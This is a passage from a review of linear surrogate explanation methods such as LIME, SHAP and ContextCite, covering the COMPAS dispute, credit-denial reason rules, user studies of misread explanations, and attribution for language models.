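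The claim that similar defendants got different scores fairly summarizes the regression, if "similar" means similar on ProPublica's list of factors. The claim that those factors can't explain the difference is too strong, because dividing age into three groups leaves much of its effect unaccounted for. *Machine Bias* made an even stronger claim, that the test had "isolated the effect of race".

### What can anyone learn while the formula is secret?

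ProPublica and Rudin's team had only the COMPAS scores of real people. They couldn't change one answer on a questionnaire and see how the score changed, so they had to infer what COMPAS does from correlations. For each model Rudin's team built that used race, they found another that was almost as accurate without it. More records of the same kind might not be enough to choose between such models, and Rudin's team acknowledges that only the designers of COMPAS could verify the team's hypotheses.

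A feature can look unimportant because the analyst measured it differently from the black box. Rudin and colleagues may have underrated criminal history for this reason in their own reconstruction of COMPAS. At first they found that COMPAS depended only weakly on it. Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, replying for Northpointe, pointed out that the software counts arrests, whereas Rudin's team had counted charges. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin's team redid the analysis with arrests and found a somewhat clearer pattern.

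Jackson and Mendoza also objected to a test in which Rudin's team left out a defendant's age but kept the age at first arrest. The two ages are the same for anyone arrested for the first time, so a model could partly infer a defendant's age from the age at first arrest. Rudin and colleagues answered that they had looked for an effect of age at first arrest and found none.

The two sides may agree on the shape of the age effect. Jackson and Mendoza called the equation in Northpointe's guide informal and said that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues took this as a sign that COMPAS does transform age, though Northpointe did not say how. They also report Northpointe's claim that the model is a logistic regression on a small set of transformed features. If that is true, COMPAS is a black box only because it is secret, and a weighted sum of the right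 features, with the right curve for age, could reproduce its scores exactly.

For defendants, secrecy can make it impossible to correct a mistake. Rudin and colleagues describe Glenn Rodríguez, who was denied parole after someone entered wrong information on his COMPAS form. He found the error but couldn't get the decision changed because he couldn't show that the error had affected his score. Running the software again with the corrected answer would have shown whether it had.

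The legal scholar Brandon Garrett, in another commentary on the paper, notes that the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed the use of COMPAS in 2016 partly because judges are free to disregard the score. But he argues that if the formula is a trade secret, a judge understands the calculation no better than the defence does. Rudin and colleagues add that a judge who doesn't know how much age contributed to a score can't sensibly weigh that score against facts it leaves out, such as a new drug treatment programme.

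*Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a commentary in the same journal, agrees that transparency is important but argues that a public formula wouldn't be enough. Risk scores only inform decisions about defendants, and no equation describes how a judge uses them. One Wisconsin case is a rare example of a judge describing a score's effect. According to *Machine Bias*, he gave Paul Zilly two years in prison for stealing a lawnmower and some tools, after seeing that COMPAS rated Zilly a high risk for violent crime. The judge later reduced the sentence to 18 months and said that he would probably have imposed that sentence originally if he hadn't seen the score. An explanation of the score would show Zilly which answers raised it, but not that it had lengthened his sentence.

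### Race as an input and race in the outcomes

Whether COMPAS reads a defendant's race is a different question from whether its results differ by race. ProPublica's answer to the first is that the questionnaire doesn't ask. Its evidence on the second comes mostly from counting errors, without any regression:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of those who did not reoffend who had a medium or high score | 44.9% | 23.5% |
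| Share of those who reoffended who had a low score | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of those with a medium or high score who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled a higher risk. The dispute over the shape of the age effect does not change this figure. However, ProPublica counted any new arrest within two years as reoffending, so the figure could partly reflect whom the police arrest.

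Rudin and colleagues object to drawing conclusions about bias from these counts. ProPublica adjusted for age and criminal record in its regression, which suggests that it would have accepted differences due to those two factors, but it didn't adjust the error rates for them. Rudin and colleagues also built a model that used only a defendant's age, and found it as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. Leaving race out of the inputs therefore doesn't make the error rates equal, which is a reason to measure outcomes whatever the formula contains.

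Tim Brennan, one of Northpointe's founders, told ProPublica that it is difficult to build a score without items that can be correlated with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that leaving them out makes the score less accurate. A surrogate fitted to the actual questionnaire would give race no weight, because there is no race field to change, but it might give joblessness a large weight. Those weights would describe the model correctly, but someone investigating discrimination would still have to find out how joblessness differs between groups.

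The COMPAS dispute therefore provides little evidence about how often LIME or SHAP identifies the wrong feature, since both methods query the model and ProPublica could not. It is better evidence about surrogates that people fit to records of past decisions. ProPublica's regression can't establish that race affected the scores, and Rudin's analysis offers a plausible alternative explanation but doesn't rule out an effect of race.

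### The reasons a lender must give

American lenders face a more specific demand than the makers of COMPAS. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons or that she can ask for them. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2022) confirmed in Circular 2022-03 that this duty applies even when a lender relies on a complex algorithm. According to *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the duty holds even if the model is too opaque for the lender itself to identify the reasons accurately.

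The Bureau addressed surrogates in a footnote to the circular. It noted that some lenders use after-the-fact explanation methods, which only approximate the model. It said lenders must still be able to validate the approximation, which may not be possible with less interpretable models. The Bureau thus did not forbid LIME or SHAP, but it required lenders to show that the reasons were accurate.

The CFPB withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. This removed the Bureau's interpretation but did not change the statute or the regulation, so lenders must still give applicants the principal reasons. It is now less clear how the Bureau would judge a lender who took those reasons from a surrogate without checking them.

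The regulation doesn't define "principal" by any of the causal tests described earlier. Its official commentary suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant. Like the five-bar chart for the applicant with 21 problems, a notice with four true reasons could leave out most of what led to a denial.

Under the commentary, a lender may also choose reasons from a scoring system in more than one way, such as by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants or for those who only just passed. The choice of average can change the main reason. Suppose a model adds 0.01 to the denial score for every $1,000 of debt and 0.03 for every recent credit application, and an applicant owes $20,000 and has made five recent applications.

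| Comparison group | Average debt | Average number of applications | Her excess from debt | Her excess from applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | $20,000 | 2 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Applicants who only just passed | $8,000 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Her debt contributes nothing when she is compared with all applicants, so the notice could omit it, but it is the main reason for her denial when she is compared with applicants who were only just approved. Both calculations are correct and the model is itself a weighted sum, so a more accurate surrogate wouldn't remove the disagreement. The second comparison is more useful to her because it shows how she differs from people who got the loan.

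In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, first published in 2022, the non-profit research group FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford tested the reasons that several explanation tools gave for credit models' outputs by changing the named features and rerunning the models. Some tools reliably named features that affected the predicted risk of default, but the tools varied in quality and none was best for every task. These results are encouraging for careful lenders, but they don't justify trusting every tool. Changing a feature that affects the predicted risk also may not be enough to reverse a refusal.

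The work on hidden features that Sullivan relied on shows that a lender could also use a notice to mislead deliberately. A regulator who suspects this would need access to the model, because the listed reasons could look ordinary.

In Europe, the right to an explanation comes from data protection law. Case C-203/22, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in February 2025, began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

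That suggestion is close to the but-for test, and it requires information that a chart of weights doesn't directly provide. It also shares the test's weakness under the OR rule, so a lender with such a rule would have to tell the applicant what would happen if both features changed.

The court also ruled that a company claiming its explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's. This procedure could have helped Rodríguez, because an official with access to the formula could have checked whether the wrong answer changed his score.

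## Do these explanations mislead people about what drove a decision?

An accurate explanation can still mislead its reader. A loan applicant who receives a chart of the reasons for her denial can go wrong in three ways. She may believe a chart that lists the wrong features, or draw a conclusion that a correct chart doesn't support, such as what to change before she applies again. Either way, she may also come to trust the lender's model more than she should. Researchers have studied all three errors in experiments, though some of the experiments showed people something other than a linear surrogate.

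### Believing a wrong explanation

To learn how much error an explanation can contain before it stops helping, researchers need to control that error exactly. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by using a fictional AI. They showed 200 online participants a series of jagged lines and said that an AI had sorted them into two classes. A line belonged to class A if one short stretch contained an added peak, and to class B if it contained an added dip. Random peaks and dips of similar size elsewhere made the stretch hard to spot. A coloured heatmap supposedly marked the part of the line that the AI had relied on.

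Some participants saw a heatmap that covered the right stretch of the line. The others saw one shifted sideways, so that it covered only 85, 70 or 55 percent of that stretch, plus an irrelevant piece of line beside it. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, everyone predicted the AI's answers for 20 new lines and then described the pattern they thought it used. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

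| Correctness of the heatmap | Participants | Average accuracy | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Participants' accuracy was clearly lower at 70 and 55 percent correctness than at 100. The comparison between 85 and 100 percent was inconclusive, because the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Baer and colleagues think there may be a threshold somewhere between 70 and 100 percent, since accuracy hardly fell further when correctness dropped below 70. But participants at 70 percent were already close to guessing, so a steady decline would also have levelled off around there.

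These results neither support nor refute the claim that small omissions are harmless. At 85 percent correctness, the loss could be anything from nothing to most of the benefit. At 70 percent, participants had lost more than three quarters of their advantage over guessing. However, sliding a heatmap sideways hides part of what mattered and highlights something that didn't, so it differs from dropping an unimportant feature. A surrogate that left out only unimportant features would belong in the 100 percent group. The experiment is better evidence about surrogates that break Sullivan's elimination rule, but it is still indirect, because the heatmaps were simulated and nobody knows how correct a typical LIME chart would be on this scale.

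Even a fully correct heatmap left many people with a false belief about the AI. Of the 51 participants who saw one, 31 described a wrong pattern. Twenty-three participants got at least 16 of 20 predictions of the AI's answers right, but only 12 of them described the pattern correctly. Nine described a wrong one and two described none. A few may have understood the pattern but been unable to describe it. Still, a researcher who measured only predictions would have counted all 23 as successes, even though an applicant who wants to know why she was denied needs the right reason.

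Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, give an example of a real LIME explanation that would have led readers to a wrong prediction. A neural network classified this sentence from a film review as positive: "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." Hase and Bansal replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and asked participants whether the network would still classify the sentence as positive, which it did not.

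LIME's explanation of the original sentence listed five words, including all three that changed. It gave each of the five a weight smaller than 0.04 and had a constant of 0.91. With the three words removed, the surrogate's probability of a positive review would still be above 0.83, so someone who relied on it would expect no change. Only 7 of 13 participants answered correctly after seeing an explanation, and none of the methods tested helped people answer better than they did without one.

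Hase and Bansal conclude that LIME failed to find the words that the prediction depended on. They may be right, but the network could also have changed its answer because of the new word "devoid". LIME tests the effect of removing words, not of replacing them, so its list could still have been accurate if "devoid" was responsible. The mistake would then be using the list to predict the effect of a new word.

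### Reading too much into a correct one

People often make that kind of mistake, even with simple charts. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. The participants looked at explanations, including a SHAP chart, of why a neural network had given an applicant a score of 31 for a higher credit limit. All nine could tell from the chart which features had the most influence and whether each had raised or lowered the score, both of which the chart shows directly.

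They had more trouble when the interviewer asked what would happen if one of the features increased. The chart doesn't show this, but four of the nine used the direction and length of the bars to answer. One participant saw that three features had contributed negatively and concluded that "their values were low and we need to increase them". Three participants also used the directions of the bars to advise Alex on how to improve his score.

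A small example shows why this reasoning fails. Suppose a lender's model adds 2 points to an approval score for each year of credit history and subtracts 3 points for each recent credit application. Applicants on average have 10 years of history and 2 recent applications. A woman with 5 years and 4 applications gets a SHAP value of −10 for her history and −6 for her applications. Both values are negative, but she needs a longer history and fewer applications to raise her score. If she read both values as advice to increase the feature, she would apply for more credit and lower her score. Moving either feature towards the average would raise her score here, but it might not in a model that isn't a weighted sum.

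The same people also misread other kinds of explanation. When a counterfactual explanation changed some features to get a better score, seven of the nine assumed those features had mattered most to the original score. All nine tried to judge feature importance from curves that show how the score changes as one feature varies. They made plausible assumptions about how an explanation worked and reasoned from those, and rarely answered that it lacked the information they wanted.

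Showing participants more explanations did not reliably fix these errors. When they saw all three kinds at once, they tended to pick a favourite and use it for every question. Some took a second explanation as confirmation of their misreading of the first. A chatbot that answered each question with the appropriate chart didn't reliably help either, because it never explained why their first inference was wrong.

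Xuan and colleagues then designed a chatbot that pointed out when an explanation couldn't answer a question, and tested it in an online experiment with 316 people. Half of the participants saw SHAP charts and half saw the curves. Within each half, one group saw only the explanation with a short note about what it showed. A second group could question the chatbot. A third group had a version that also supplied an explanation that could answer the question. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. For six of the questions, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

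| Questions | Explanation only | Told what it can't show | Also given one that can |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP charts, answerable | 67.6% correct | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| SHAP charts, not answerable | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves, not answerable | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

With only a SHAP chart and a note, people failed to recognise more than 70 percent of the questions that the chart couldn't answer. The full chatbot cut that error rate to about a third. People also improved on the questions that the chart could answer, which suggests that the repeated warnings hadn't simply taught them to choose "cannot tell" more often, since that habit would have hurt them on those questions. The experiment didn't test whether the improvement lasts, and the chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each practice applicant, which few real applicants would do.

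Technical training doesn't reliably prevent such errors. Xuan and colleagues cite Kaur and colleagues' finding that data scientists widely misused interpretability tools, and other work showing that practitioners' expectations of local explanations didn't always match the methods' assumptions.

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, studied how people reason with these charts by asking 20 undergraduates to think aloud while predicting a model's output with the help of LIME or SHAP. In one of the two versions of the charts, each bar's direction showed which answer a feature pushed the prediction towards. All the students who saw this version ended up roughly adding the bars together, often looking only at the longest ones.

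The other version showed how important each feature was but not the direction of its effect. Students used several strategies, some of them mistaken. One student decided that the wine was of one type whenever "Vinegar Taint" was more important than alcohol, without looking at how much of either the wine contained. Others became confused and ignored the explanation.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues then tested 335 people online and identified the strategy that best matched each person's answers. Among people shown a chart without directions, 22 to 35 percent, depending on the dataset, answered as if they were ignoring the chart. These figures exclude people whose answers looked random. The real share of confused readers may be higher, because another 165 people failed the comprehension questions and did not take part.

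Adding up the bars makes sense only if the chart shows all the bars that matter. The charts in this experiment covered all five of the model's features, so the sum was informative. When a LIME chart has dropped features, like the one for Padmanabhan and colleagues' low-risk heart patient, adding up its bars can lead to the wrong answer, and a reader who learned to do this on complete charts would have no reason to expect that.

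### What people conclude from a missing feature

The best evidence that people assume a missing feature played no part in a decision comes from an experiment in *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019), which asked 41 law students whether they would trust a model enough to use it in bail decisions. The model relied on race and gender, which the students had earlier said it should not use, and ignored previous jail terms and missed court dates, which they thought it should use. Each student saw either the model's own rules or one of three explanations of them.

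| What the students saw | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|
| The model's own rules, which used race and gender | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
| An explanation with none of those four features | 70% |
| An explanation with jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 88% |

Most of the reasons the students gave for their answers depended on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation. They evidently took the absence of these features to mean that the model didn't use them, even though Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. A high fidelity score would have reassured them further, since all three explanations matched the model on more than 97 percent of cases.

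This is a problem for Fleisher's suggestion that an omission can signal that a feature is unimportant. The students took the omission of race to mean that race was unimportant, and they were wrong. Their inference was sensible given what they saw, because people normally expect a list of the factors behind a decision to include race if it was one of them.

The experiment tested explanations that were deliberately made to mislead, so it doesn't show how often ordinary ones mislead people. The explanations were lists of if-then rules that described the whole model, not linear surrogates for one decision. Each group had only about ten people, so the exact figures could easily change in a larger study, though the difference between 10 and 70 percent is too large to dismiss. Six other students could ask for different explanations of the same model, including ones organised by race and gender,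 and only one of them trusted the model.

An explanation that does show the troubling feature can have the opposite effect. Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated this with LIME and a classifier they had deliberately trained badly. It was supposed to tell wolves from huskies, but every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, then showed them the same photographs again with LIME's explanations.

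| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is evidence that a linear surrogate can correct a false belief. But no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, and some students might have noticed the snow on a second look. Snow is also easy to recognise as a cause because it is visible in the picture and obviously irrelevant to the species. The classifier had no second flaw, so the study could not test whether people would overlook a flaw that LIME left out.

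Ribeiro and colleagues also tested people with no expertise in machine learning, using the newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity. One classifier had learned from the original posts and another from posts with many of the misleading words removed. The first was about five points more accurate on posts reserved for testing, but on websites about religion it scored 57.3 percent, against 69.0 percent for the second. In each version of the test, 100 online workers compared explanations of up to six words each for a handful of posts, and most could tell which classifier would do better in the real world. In a further experiment, workers marked words that a classifier shouldn't use, and classifiers retrained without those words did better on the websites.

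The law students and the husky students both adjusted their trust to fit what they saw, but only the husky students' explanations included the feature that should have worried them. The lists in the newsgroup tests also included the misleading words. These experiments show that LIME can help people find a fault when its short list includes the fault, but they don't show how well people do when the list omits it.

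### Can people predict the model better?

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do. Hase and Bansal used this test with 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one computer science or statistics course, collecting 2,166 answers. The students predicted a model's output before and after seeing explanations, either for new cases or for altered versions of the cases explained. Hase and Bansal chose the cases so that students couldn't do well just by guessing the true answer.

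LIME raised accuracy by 11.25 percentage points on a table of census data, where the average before any explanations was 70.7 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 20 points. On film reviews, LIME raised accuracy by 0.99 points, with an interval from about −9 to 11. None of the other four methods had a clear effect on either kind of data, although one helped when the results for altered cases were pooled.

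The census result is encouraging but not conclusive. Hase and Bansal made ten such comparisons, one for each of five methods on two kinds of data. If no method worked and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still produce a result as strong as LIME's about 13 percent of the time. The difference between tables and text makes sense, though, because a table has the same few columns for every person, so what someone learns about education or working hours in one case can help with the next. The words LIME lists for one film review may not appear in another.

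*CoAX* also suggests that people can learn from explanation charts for tabular data. After practising with LIME or SHAP, participants tended to predict the model's output better than people who had never seen an explanation, even once the charts were removed. They did best while they could see two-directional charts. But adding up the bars on such a chart nearly produces the model's answer, so this result is weaker evidence that they understood the model.

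In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) recruited 173 online workers, about 25 for each of seven groups. Five of the groups worked with a BERT model that the researchers had trained to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. It was right about 90 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for people. Participants guessed how BERT would classify a review, then edited the review to lower BERT's confidence without changing what the review said about the hotel.

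During practice, some groups saw highlights on the words that an explanation method rated as important. The methods included LIME and a global linear surrogate, a single weighted sum of words that Arora and colleagues had fitted to BERT's verdicts on about 13,700 other reviews. One group saw the surrogate's highlights and a list of the 20 words with the largest weights for each verdict. Nobody saw explanations during the test rounds.

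| Explanation during practice | Correct guesses of the verdict | Verdicts reversed in the test | Average fall in confidence in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| Global surrogate | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| Global surrogate and word lists | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

The global surrogate with word lists helped people change BERT's output. Arora and colleagues estimate that it added 14.3 points to the average fall in confidence, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 8.7 to 19.9. Without the lists, it added an estimated 5.0 points, and the interval just included zero. LIME made no detectable difference.

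The test rounds put LIME at some disadvantage, because its explanations had been of other reviews. But LIME didn't help during practice either, when people could see its highlights on the review they were editing. They reversed 14.4 percent of BERT's verdicts with LIME and 15.0 percent with no explanation. People did use the highlights. When their first edit replaced a word, that word was among the most strongly highlighted fifth 67 percent of the time. But editing those words changed BERT's confidence less than editing the words that the global surrogate highlighted, so LIME seems to have highlighted the wrong words for this task.

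The word lists also had the advantage of including words that people could add to a review, whereas a LIME explanation covers only the words already in it. In the test rounds, 18 percent of the insertions by the group with word lists included a word from the lists.

The global surrogate's success supports Páez's view that a simple model of a black box can be valuable for what people can do with it. The surrogate matched BERT's verdict on only 88 percent of reviews, but people who learned from it could change BERT's output. That is good evidence that the surrogate's words had a causal effect on the output. However, no group became reliably better at guessing BERT's verdicts. People learned some ways to push BERT in one direction without learning how it weighed everything in a review. An applicant could similarly know a few changes that usually help but not why the lender had turned her down.

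Complete explanations can also be hard to use. Arora and colleagues describe an earlier study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which people could predict the output of a linear model with two features but not one with eight, even though they could have read every weight in the larger model. So the applicant with 21 problems on her file might get little use from a chart with 21 correct bars.

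### Can readers recognise a bad explanation?

Wrong or incomplete explanations would do less harm if people could spot them. Hase and Bansal asked their students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. LIME got the highest average rating of the five methods on both kinds of data, 5.36 for the census table and 4.78 for film reviews. It had almost no measured benefit on the film reviews. Students who rated an explanation higher were not detectably more likely to use it to predict the model's output correctly.

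Similarly, Baer and colleagues found that 59 percent of people who had seen fully correct heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 40 percent of those who had seen 70 percent correct heatmaps and 37 percent of those who had seen 55 percent correct ones, although both groups predicted little better than chance. People's ratings of the explanation were related to their accuracy mainly when the heatmap was fully correct. With worse heatmaps, people who felt they understood did hardly any better than those who didn't.

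A lender therefore can't find out whether its charts mislead applicants by asking them whether the charts are clear. Xuan and colleagues recommend asking people questions that an explanation can't answer and letting them say that it can't. In their experiment, two groups saw the same kind of SHAP chart. People who had learned only what the chart couldn't show rated it as less detailed than people who had seen it with just a note.

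## Do linear surrogates work for large language models?

The models discussed so far mostly turn their input into a single score. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, instead takes a text that may be thousands of words long and writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every possible next token a probability.

A language model's input can have thousands of words as features, so a short explanation has to leave out nearly all of them. Words also depend on one another for their meaning, so interactions between them are the norm. But researchers who have a copy of the model can change numbers inside it as well as words in its input, so they can test explanations in ways that a loan applicant can't.

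### Which sentences led to an answer?

When a model answers a question about a long article, its reply might depend on one sentence in the article, on a misreading of another, or on something the model learned in training. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses a linear surrogate to find out which.

ContextCite looks for the passages that caused a model to write a statement, whereas an ordinary citation points to a passage that supports it. If the model misreads a sentence in an article and writes something false, that sentence caused the statement even though nothing in the article supports it.

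ContextCite gives each sentence a switch. For every altered copy of the article, it sets each switch on or off with equal probability, deletes the sentences that are off, and records the probability p that the model would write the same reply. It then uses a lasso to fit

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it isn't, b is a constant, and the weight wᵢ is the sentence's score. The left side is the log odds of the reply. Cohen-Wang and colleagues prefer log odds because a weighted sum can take any value, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1.

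The choice of scale also affects what counts as an interaction. Suppose deleting either of two sentences halves the odds of the reply, from 8 to 4, and deleting both lowers them to 2. In log odds, the two effects add up exactly. But each deletion alone lowers the probability by about 0.09, while deleting both lowers it by 0.22.

ContextCite counts all copies equally, whereas LIME counts those close to the original more heavily. For a 98-sentence article, nearly every copy lacks 34 to 64 sentences. The weights therefore describe how the model responds when about half the article is missing, which may differ from how it responds when only one sentence is missing.

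Each copy requires another run of the model, so fewer copies take less computation. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, 32 copies were enough for an article of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, because infinitely many sets of weights fit equally well. A lasso can often find the right ones if only a few sentences matter. Two mattered here, and the effect of deleting both was nearly the sum of the effects of deleting each one separately. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the same kind of surrogate to trace output to single tokens, and gives the same reason for expecting it to work.

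Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked whether only a few sentences usually matter by counting those whose removal changed the probability of a statement by at least a factor of two. They often found few, even in long articles. But this is the but-for test, so if an article gives the answer in two sentences, the count may leave out both.

ContextCite itself handles backups better. Suppose the reply has a probability of 0.9 if at least one of the two sentences is present and 0.1 if neither is. Each sentence then gets a weight of about 2.2 before the lasso shrinks it, because the other sentence is missing from half of the copies.

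### How well does ContextCite work?

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used two measures. One is a deletion test:

top-k drop = log p(reply, whole article) − log p(reply, article without the k highest-scoring sentences)

A larger drop is better, but the test has the usual faults of deletion tests and doesn't cover the sentences that a short list would omit. For k = 1, no method can do better than deleting each sentence in turn and picking the one with the largest effect.

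The other measure, the linear datamodeling score, covers every sentence. It takes new copies of the article with random sentences removed, adds up the scores of the sentences left in each, and calculates the rank correlation between these totals and the actual probabilities of the reply. This is a kind of fidelity, but it only checks whether the surrogate ranks the copies correctly.

The tests used two models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, and up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of questions and one of news articles to summarize. With only 32 copies, ContextCite matched or beat four alternatives on both measures. One alternative deleted a single sentence at a time, and the others used the model's attention weights, its gradients, or the similarity in meaning between each sentence and the reply. When someone had planted malicious instructions in the text to control the reply,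 ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the sentences it ranks highest affect the output.

In another experiment, the researchers gave Llama-3-8B only the highest-scoring sentences and asked the question again. On two sets of questions, the answers were more accurate on average than with the whole text, so some answers must have changed. In those cases the discarded sentences had, together, made a difference to the original answer, so the list of kept sentences would fail Sullivan's elimination rule.

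### When effects don't add up

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) argue in *SPEX* that weighted sums are inadequate for language. Their example is a film review containing the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" changes a sentiment model's output from positive to negative. LIME and SHAP give "never" and "fails" separate positive weights, which don't show that the two words count as praise only because they occur together.

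Their method, SPEX, adds terms for groups of features:

f(v) = Σ F(T) · (−1)^(number of features in T that are present in v)

Here f(v) is the model's output for an altered copy v, the sum runs over groups T of features, and F(T) is the coefficient of each group. The factor after F(T) is 1 if an even number of the group's features are present and −1 if an odd number are. If the sum includes every group, it reproduces the model exactly. These are the coefficients for the three rules that caused trouble for bar charts:

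| Rule | Constant | Each feature alone | The pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| AND | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| XOR | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

A negative coefficient for a single feature means that its presence raises the output on average. OR and AND have the same single-feature coefficients, which is why their bars looked identical, but their pair coefficients have opposite signs. XOR has only a constant and a pair term, so a weighted sum of single features captures none of its dependence on the inputs, but this form expresses it in two terms.

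Finding the groups that matter is hard because 100 words form about 75 million groups of five. SPEX assumes that only a few groups have large coefficients. It chooses which words to mask using an error-correcting code, which lets a receiver recover a message from a noisy signal. SPEX treats the important groups as the message and decodes them from the changes in the model's output.

Kang and colleagues compared how well each surrogate matched the model on randomly masked inputs, using R², which they call faithfulness. These are some of their averages:

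| Task | Length of input | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Judging film reviews | 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | −6.77 |
| Questions that combine several articles (HotpotQA) | 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| Questions that combine several articles (HotpotQA) | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |
| Questions that require counting or sorting (DROP) | 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.43 | −5.29 |

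A negative R² means that the surrogate did worse than always predicting the average output. LIME's results are stronger evidence against additivity than SHAP's, because SHAP's values only have to add up to the difference between two particular outputs. A HotpotQA question typically needs facts from two articles, so losing either fact can make the answer wrong, as under the AND rule. On the shortest of these inputs, LIME reproduced only 38 percent of the variation.

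The gap between SPEX and LIME is smaller for long inputs. With 64 or more features, SPEX's R² was 0.05 to 0.24 higher, depending on the task and input length. On some long inputs, both methods left about half of the variation unexplained.

ContextCite also did well on HotpotQA, which seems to conflict with LIME's low scores there. But the models were different, and ContextCite explained one sentence of the reply at a time. The measures also differed, and a surrogate can rank altered copies fairly well while badly mispredicting how much the output changes.

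SPEX's groups also matched human judgement on HotpotQA. In one example with 128 sentences, its most important group of three was exactly the three sentences people had marked as necessary for the answer. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) questions how much such matches prove, because people marked a plain set of passages while SPEX produces interactions. It also notes that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets. In addition, people marked what supports the answer, which may not be what the model used.

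An altered version of the trolley problem provides a more direct check. The runaway trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The story's last sentence adds that pulling it may strain the reader, who hasn't stretched. That should make the right answer even easier, but according to SPEX, many of the sentence's words pushed the model Llama 3.2 3B towards the wrong one. The model was right in 11.8 percent of 1,000 runs with the sentence, and 20.8 percent of the time without it. Deleting the sentence confirmed what the surrogate had suggested, though only for this one puzzle.

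### The price of including interactions

For an input of 100 features, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts this roughly tenfold by using the fact that when a group of features matters, the smaller groups inside it usually matter too. In two tasks, removing one feature from an important group left another important group more than 80 percent of the time. Boosted decision trees learn such patterns easily, so ProxySPEX trains them to predict the model's output on masked copies of the input, then converts the trees into coefficients for groups of features.

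Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with a lasso on single features, the type of surrogate that ContextCite uses. ProxySPEX's R² was about 15 to 25 percent higher across four datasets. In a deletion test, removing the features it selected changed the output over 20 percent more than removing those the lasso selected. ProxySPEX also kept improving with more runs after the lasso had stopped. We would expect this if the lasso's remaining errors came from interactions between features, which it can't represent even with more data.

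Even so, the smallest number of runs in this comparison is about 1,300 for an input of 100 features, compared with 32 in the ContextCite example. ProxySPEX also needs about 200 coefficients to keep its accuracy, so someone who reads only the top five is again relying on a short list. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder to understand than single weights.

The ProxySPEX simulations also show that the trees do worse when a group matters but the smaller groups inside it don't. The fraud filter's XOR rule is an extreme case. ProxySPEX is therefore least reliable for interactions that a weighted sum misses completely.

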